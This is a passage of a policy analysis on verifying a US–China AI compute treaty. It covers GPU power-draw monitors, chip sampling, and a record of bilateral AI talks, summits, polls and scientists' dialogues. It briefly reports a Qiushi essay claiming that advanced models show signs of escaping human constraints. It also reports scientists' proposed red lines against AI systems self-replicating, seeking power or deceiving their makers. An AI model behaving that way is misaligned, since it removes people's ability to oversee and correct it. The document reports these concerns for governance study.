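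In a November paper, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current that one H200 drew during permitted work and had a program flag anything different, rather than teaching it to recognise training. This suits a treaty because inspectors need not foresee how a state might cheat. The program caught all 188 episodes of undeclared training in a day of recordings, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

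The false-alarm figure is limited evidence because the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. For the half-hour of real inference, Kimpson could say only that the rate was probably below 6.3 alarms an hour. The permitted work also came from a single small model, whereas a commercial data centre runs many models under changing loads. Inspectors would have to record all of these before using the monitor. If they missed one, the alarm would sound almost constantly while it ran. If an operator corrupted the recording, the monitor could miss training and still appear to work normally. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and later test the monitor with training they knew about. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in IAEA inspections, which leads to an investigation but does not prove a violation.

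Recognising training is different from measuring how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much hidden work a perfect power meter would fail to rule out. The difficulty is that the energy used per operation varies. If the declared work could honestly have used anything from 80 to 100 units of energy, inspectors cannot object to a reading of 100, even if the work really used 80 and something else used the rest. Roughly,

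largest hidden work = unexplained energy ÷ energy per hidden operation

On Nvidia's A100 chips, the worst-case estimate of undeclared work that could go undetected was 116% of the machine's declared capacity, so the meter alone ruled out very little. When inspectors could also re-run the declared work under known conditions, the figure fell to 5.9% in the most favourable case.

Whether 5.9% is good enough depends on the treaty's compute limit. If the same fraction applied to a site with 100,000 H100s, the work that inspectors could not rule out would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in two days and 10^26 FLOP in about six and a half months. This is an upper bound on hidden work, and a cheat might manage much less. Still, power meters look far more useful for enforcing a high limit than a low one.

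### Whole data centres and hidden ones

None of the experiments on real hardware used more than eight chips at once, whereas a treaty would have to cover sites with many thousands. The larger scale may make detection easier, because the chips in a large training run compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, which makes the site's power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm. Using data from a mathematical model, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings. At that rate, a site with one meter would produce about three false alarms a day, unless inspectors combined recordings over a longer period. Kimpson and colleagues also point out that other work with a similar rhythm would set off the alarm.

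Meters cannot help at a site that inspectors do not know about, and satellites may miss a well-hidden site. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips instead of searching for buildings, particularly since developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several smaller sites.

Huawei's expected output for 2026 is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. If the equivalent of 1,000 H100s were missing, a little over 0.1% of that output, the sampling formula implies that inspectors with a complete list of the chips would need to ask for about 2,600 at random to have a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. For the same chance of detecting 1,000 missing chips among Nvidia's expected output for the year, equivalent to 23 million H100s, they would need about 69,000 checks. That would be a large programme, but not an absurdly large one given the price of the chips.

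Sampling chips is therefore easier than making sure the list of chips is complete. Sampling would fail if a factory left chips off the list, if chips were smuggled, or if nobody had recorded who owned older ones. The three layers that depend on people could help detect a large hidden cluster, because hiding one involves builders, suppliers and engineers as well as programmers, but nobody has measured how often those layers would succeed.

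No one has tried the technical layers between rivals either. The UK's AI Security Institute has run confidential safety tests with Anthropic using chip security features, but the two were cooperating. A convincing pilot would put outside meters on a working cluster of several thousand chips in each country. The host's engineers would try to run undeclared training, and the other side's engineers would try to catch them. The pilot would have to last for months of ordinary commercial use so that both governments learned how many false alarms to expect. The host would also have to be satisfied that no model weights or other secrets had leaked.

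The pilot would also have to test whether inspectors could detect hidden chips. Each government could secretly set aside a few hundred chips from an agreed production batch and challenge the other's inspectors to discover that they were missing. Beijing would have to open the records of SMIC and Huawei to those inspectors, and Washington the records of Nvidia and its customers. Both governments may find this harder to accept than a meter on a power cable.

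## The record of talks, joint statements and polls

Washington and Beijing have never publicly discussed giving each other that kind of access. They have held official talks on AI since 2024, and their presidents have raised AI at four meetings. A commitment from these talks and meetings counts for more if both governments publish it in the same words than if a single official describes it on television the next day, and press reports have often confused the two.

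### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department's technology office led for the United States, and the Foreign Ministry's North America department led for China. Arms control officials led neither delegation. The two governments issued no joint statement. Washington said it had raised China's misuse of AI. Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, so compute did come up, but as a grievance.

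Two months later China suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan. Even so, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government recorded this in its own account of the meeting. The two governments did not sign a treaty, define "human control" or provide any way to check that it was being kept.

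The Lima promise was easy to make, because the United States, Britain and France had made a similar one in 2022 and no president wants to hand the decision to use nuclear weapons to a computer. In the terms of the earlier model, cheating offered little gain, so the two leaders did not need inspectors. A limit on training runs would be much harder to agree on. But the Lima statement is evidence against the idea that rivalry rules out any agreement on AI, since neither side withdrew it after Washington tightened its chip controls again the following month.

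The Geneva channel ended with the Biden administration. Asia Society says this was mainly because generalist diplomats ran it and no agency with both technical knowledge and authority over advanced models had a stake in continuing it.

### Beijing, May 2026

Some reports of Donald Trump's visit to Beijing described a signed AI pact. They probably stemmed from a remark by the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which the Council on Foreign Relations recorded at the time. Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors.

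The published documents contain no such pact. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covers Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry, rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said two days later that the leaders had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments". The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, noted that Guo was confirming what Bessent had already said. The May outcome was therefore an agreement to talk, which Beijing announced formally and Washington announced only through its treasury secretary. Neither government has claimed to have a secret text, though one is conceivable.

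Such mismatches were not limited to AI. Mulrenan (2026) found in *US presidency* that each side cited summit agreements that the other had not immediately confirmed. The new Board of Trade will not fill the gap either. It deals with "non-sensitive goods", and the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that this appears to exclude advanced chips, AI and export controls.

Beijing did have a new reason to talk. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society described the Chinese reaction to Mythos, a model with formidable hacking abilities that Anthropic had released only to a limited group. Officials first suspected American hype or a pretext for shutting China out. Later they began to worry that American firms could build such tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed. That worry gives China an interest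 in rules on misuse and crisis communication, but no obvious interest in capping its own compute, and it might even make China want more.

### Washington, September 2026

On 20 September, shortly before Xi's state visit, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks. Bessent said afterwards that he hoped to start on protocols for the main risks, including runaway AI agents and non-state actors, according to 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. China's Commerce Ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

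The summit then produced the firmest written commitments so far. The seventh outcome in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) establishes an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), uses almost the same words. The main difference is that the White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese list calls it AI throughout.

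Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, added that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other, and noted that some had compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". That comparison is only partly encouraging. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and signed a partial nuclear test ban within weeks, but they did not let inspectors into each other's missile bases until after a 1987 treaty. A channel is also useless if one side does not answer, as when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

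### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent set out a slightly fuller agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

When the presidents met on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. Both remarks come from the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), which lists no new agreement on AI and does not mention a session of the dialogue promised for that month. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*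 (2026) stressed the contrast between the two men and reported Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go well beyond Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons, but so far the only evidence for it is Bessent's account. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how it would work.

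None of the published outcomes from Lima to Shenzhen mentions a limit on compute, a count of chips or inspections. Neither government is known to have proposed any of these measures, so their absence is weaker evidence that international compute governance is impossible than a rejection would be. The two sides chose what to discuss, and in September they deliberately left chips out.

### Biden's approach and Trump's

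The Biden and Trump administrations both restricted chip sales to China while holding narrow talks with it about AI risk. They differed more over which institutions to use. Biden gave the talks to security officials and diplomats and supported international declarations on AI safety, while Trump gave them to the Treasury as part of a trade negotiation and has treated multilateral bodies with suspicion.

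Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as writing soon after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejects "a globalist scheme of control". That position would be very hard to reconcile with an international agency that inspected data centres. A deal between the two governments alone, with each inspecting the other, might be consistent with his wording, but hardly with its intent. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes him making the point more briefly that month: "Whoever wins with AI wins."

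Tying AI to trade has given the AI dialogue a minister who is close to the president and wants results, which the Geneva talks lacked. It also means that disputes over tariffs and rare earths could disrupt the dialogue. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported that the September summit extended the trade truce by only two months. The presidents are due to discuss the truce again in Miami in mid-December.

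Even a president who wanted a deal would need an agency to carry it out. Asia Society argues that neither country has given the people who know how to test advanced models the authority to act, and that the officials who have authority lack this expertise. The main American testing centre, CAISI, has no power over model releases, and the White House removed its new director after four days. China has no evaluator with clear authority. Asia Society therefore expects one to two years of work on limited measures, starting with cybersecurity and biological misuse, rather than a single arms control treaty. Its analysis covers model testing. Chip inspections would require even more staff and legal power, and neither government has named an agency to conduct them.

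### Who signs international declarations

A series of international AI summits has given both countries repeated chances to put their names to something.

| Summit | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Signed | Took part but did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |

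In the Bletchley declaration, 28 countries and the European Union warned of potentially catastrophic harm from the most advanced models. The Paris text dealt more with inclusion and sustainability, and Vice-President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation at the summit. In New Delhi, the United States and China joined more than 80 other countries in endorsing a voluntary text that favoured wider access to AI. Kratsios said at the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, so its signature evidently meant little.

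None of the four texts limits compute or provides for inspection. Whether a country signs seems to depend on who is in office and how the text is framed, and neither government had to give anything up. Military AI is a harder subject, and the trend there is worse. Both countries endorsed a general call for responsible use at a conference in The Hague in 2023, but declined to endorse the text of the successor conference in Spain in February 2026. Nine months later, Bessent described the presidents' understanding on the same subject.

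### China's official position

Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It calls for AI that is always under human control, risk-based testing, and a governing institution within the United Nations. It also insists on national sovereignty and opposes "technological monopolies" and coercive measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. In practice, this means opposing the American chip controls.

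The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 proposed shared work on safety testing and emergency response, but it also urged countries to build more computing capacity and help poorer countries get it. At the conference where the plan was released, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. Such an organisation would mainly spread AI, including some of what a strict compute treaty would have to restrict.

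Chinese warnings about AI have since become stronger. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Although the essay falls short of a negotiating position, if China's leaders believe its warnings, they should value an open race less. Bengio's case for a treaty depends on that change in outlook.

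The initiative and the action plan neither accept nor rule out foreign inspection of data centres. China's conduct under the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that its answer would depend on the terms. It has received hundreds of visits by international inspectors, many of them to ordinary chemical plants, so it does not object in principle to foreigners checking declared commercial sites. Both China and the United States are more reluctant to open undeclared sites. The convention lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site it suspects, but no member has ever done so, and American law allows the president to refuse one on grounds of national security. Both governments would probably be as reluctant to allow searches for hidden data centres.

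### What polls say

Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, and 9% preferred speed with fewer rules. But 79% also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Most Americans therefore want both safety rules and a lead over other countries, though the pollsters did not ask them to choose between the two.

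The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025 and found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. The question didn't mention China or inspectors. Support might fall if respondents heard that a rival could cheat, or rise if they heard that the rival would be bound by the same rules.

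There is less comparable evidence from China. In an Ipsos survey of 32 countries in the spring of 2024, 83% of Chinese respondents said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39% of Americans. Ipsos surveyed people online, and its Chinese respondents were more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. People who are enthusiastic about AI products can also support limits on the most dangerous models. None of the three surveys included a question about a compute treaty, and public opinion influences policy less in China than in the United States.

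### Scientists' talks and their influence

Informal proposals go much further than official ones. Track-two dialogues bring together scholars, scientists and former officials who are not negotiating for their governments. The most specific results come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Western scientists such as Bengio and Stuart Russell meet Chinese colleagues including Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu.

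In their first statement, from a meeting in England in October 2023, they asked governments to register advanced models and monitor large data centres. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed five red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its makers. They also wanted each country to register training runs above a compute or capability threshold. In Venice that September they called for research into methods that could one day verify another country's declarations of large training runs. In Shanghai in July 2025 they asked for red lines that others could verify and an international body to coordinate them.

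Together, these statements contain the beginnings of a compute agreement, and senior Chinese scientists signed them. That is good evidence that such an agreement is not inherently unacceptable in China. The signatories may not be typical, however, because the dialogues attract people who already worry about the subject.

Other Chinese experts are more guarded. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua, said in Paris in 2025 that hostility between the two countries was holding back safety work, and defended China's practice of releasing models openly. Scholars at Fudan University have been fairly optimistic about official talks. In *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), they looked for a move from reopening dialogue to managing strategic risk, and after the summit they called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising". Lee also describes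 Chinese security hawks who distrust even the purchase of American chips, and they would presumably distrust American inspectors more.

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a separate dialogue since 2019, mostly about military AI. Participants have discussed which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack, and in 2024 they published a glossary to give both sides shared definitions of basic terms. The Tsinghua centre has since discussed the new official dialogue in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*.

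The nuclear statement is the most plausible example of such talks changing policy. Chinese and American specialists had discussed military AI for five years before Lima, and Beijing then endorsed a principle it had not previously affirmed jointly with Washington. But the American government had already adopted the principle in 2022 and had its own reasons to press for it. The talks may have made agreement easier, but nobody outside the two governments can say how much.

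The claim is weaker for Xi's language about human control. It appeared in the 2023 initiative before the scientists issued their first statement, so they cannot have been its source. They may instead have influence inside China through several participants, including Yao, who also belong to the network of institutions that China set up in 2025 to represent it in international work on AI safety. Asia Society lists that network among the bodies with a stake in the official dialogue, but not among those with the power to decide.

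Three years after the scientists first asked governments to monitor large data centres, no text agreed by Washington and Beijing includes the proposal, even as a topic for discussion.
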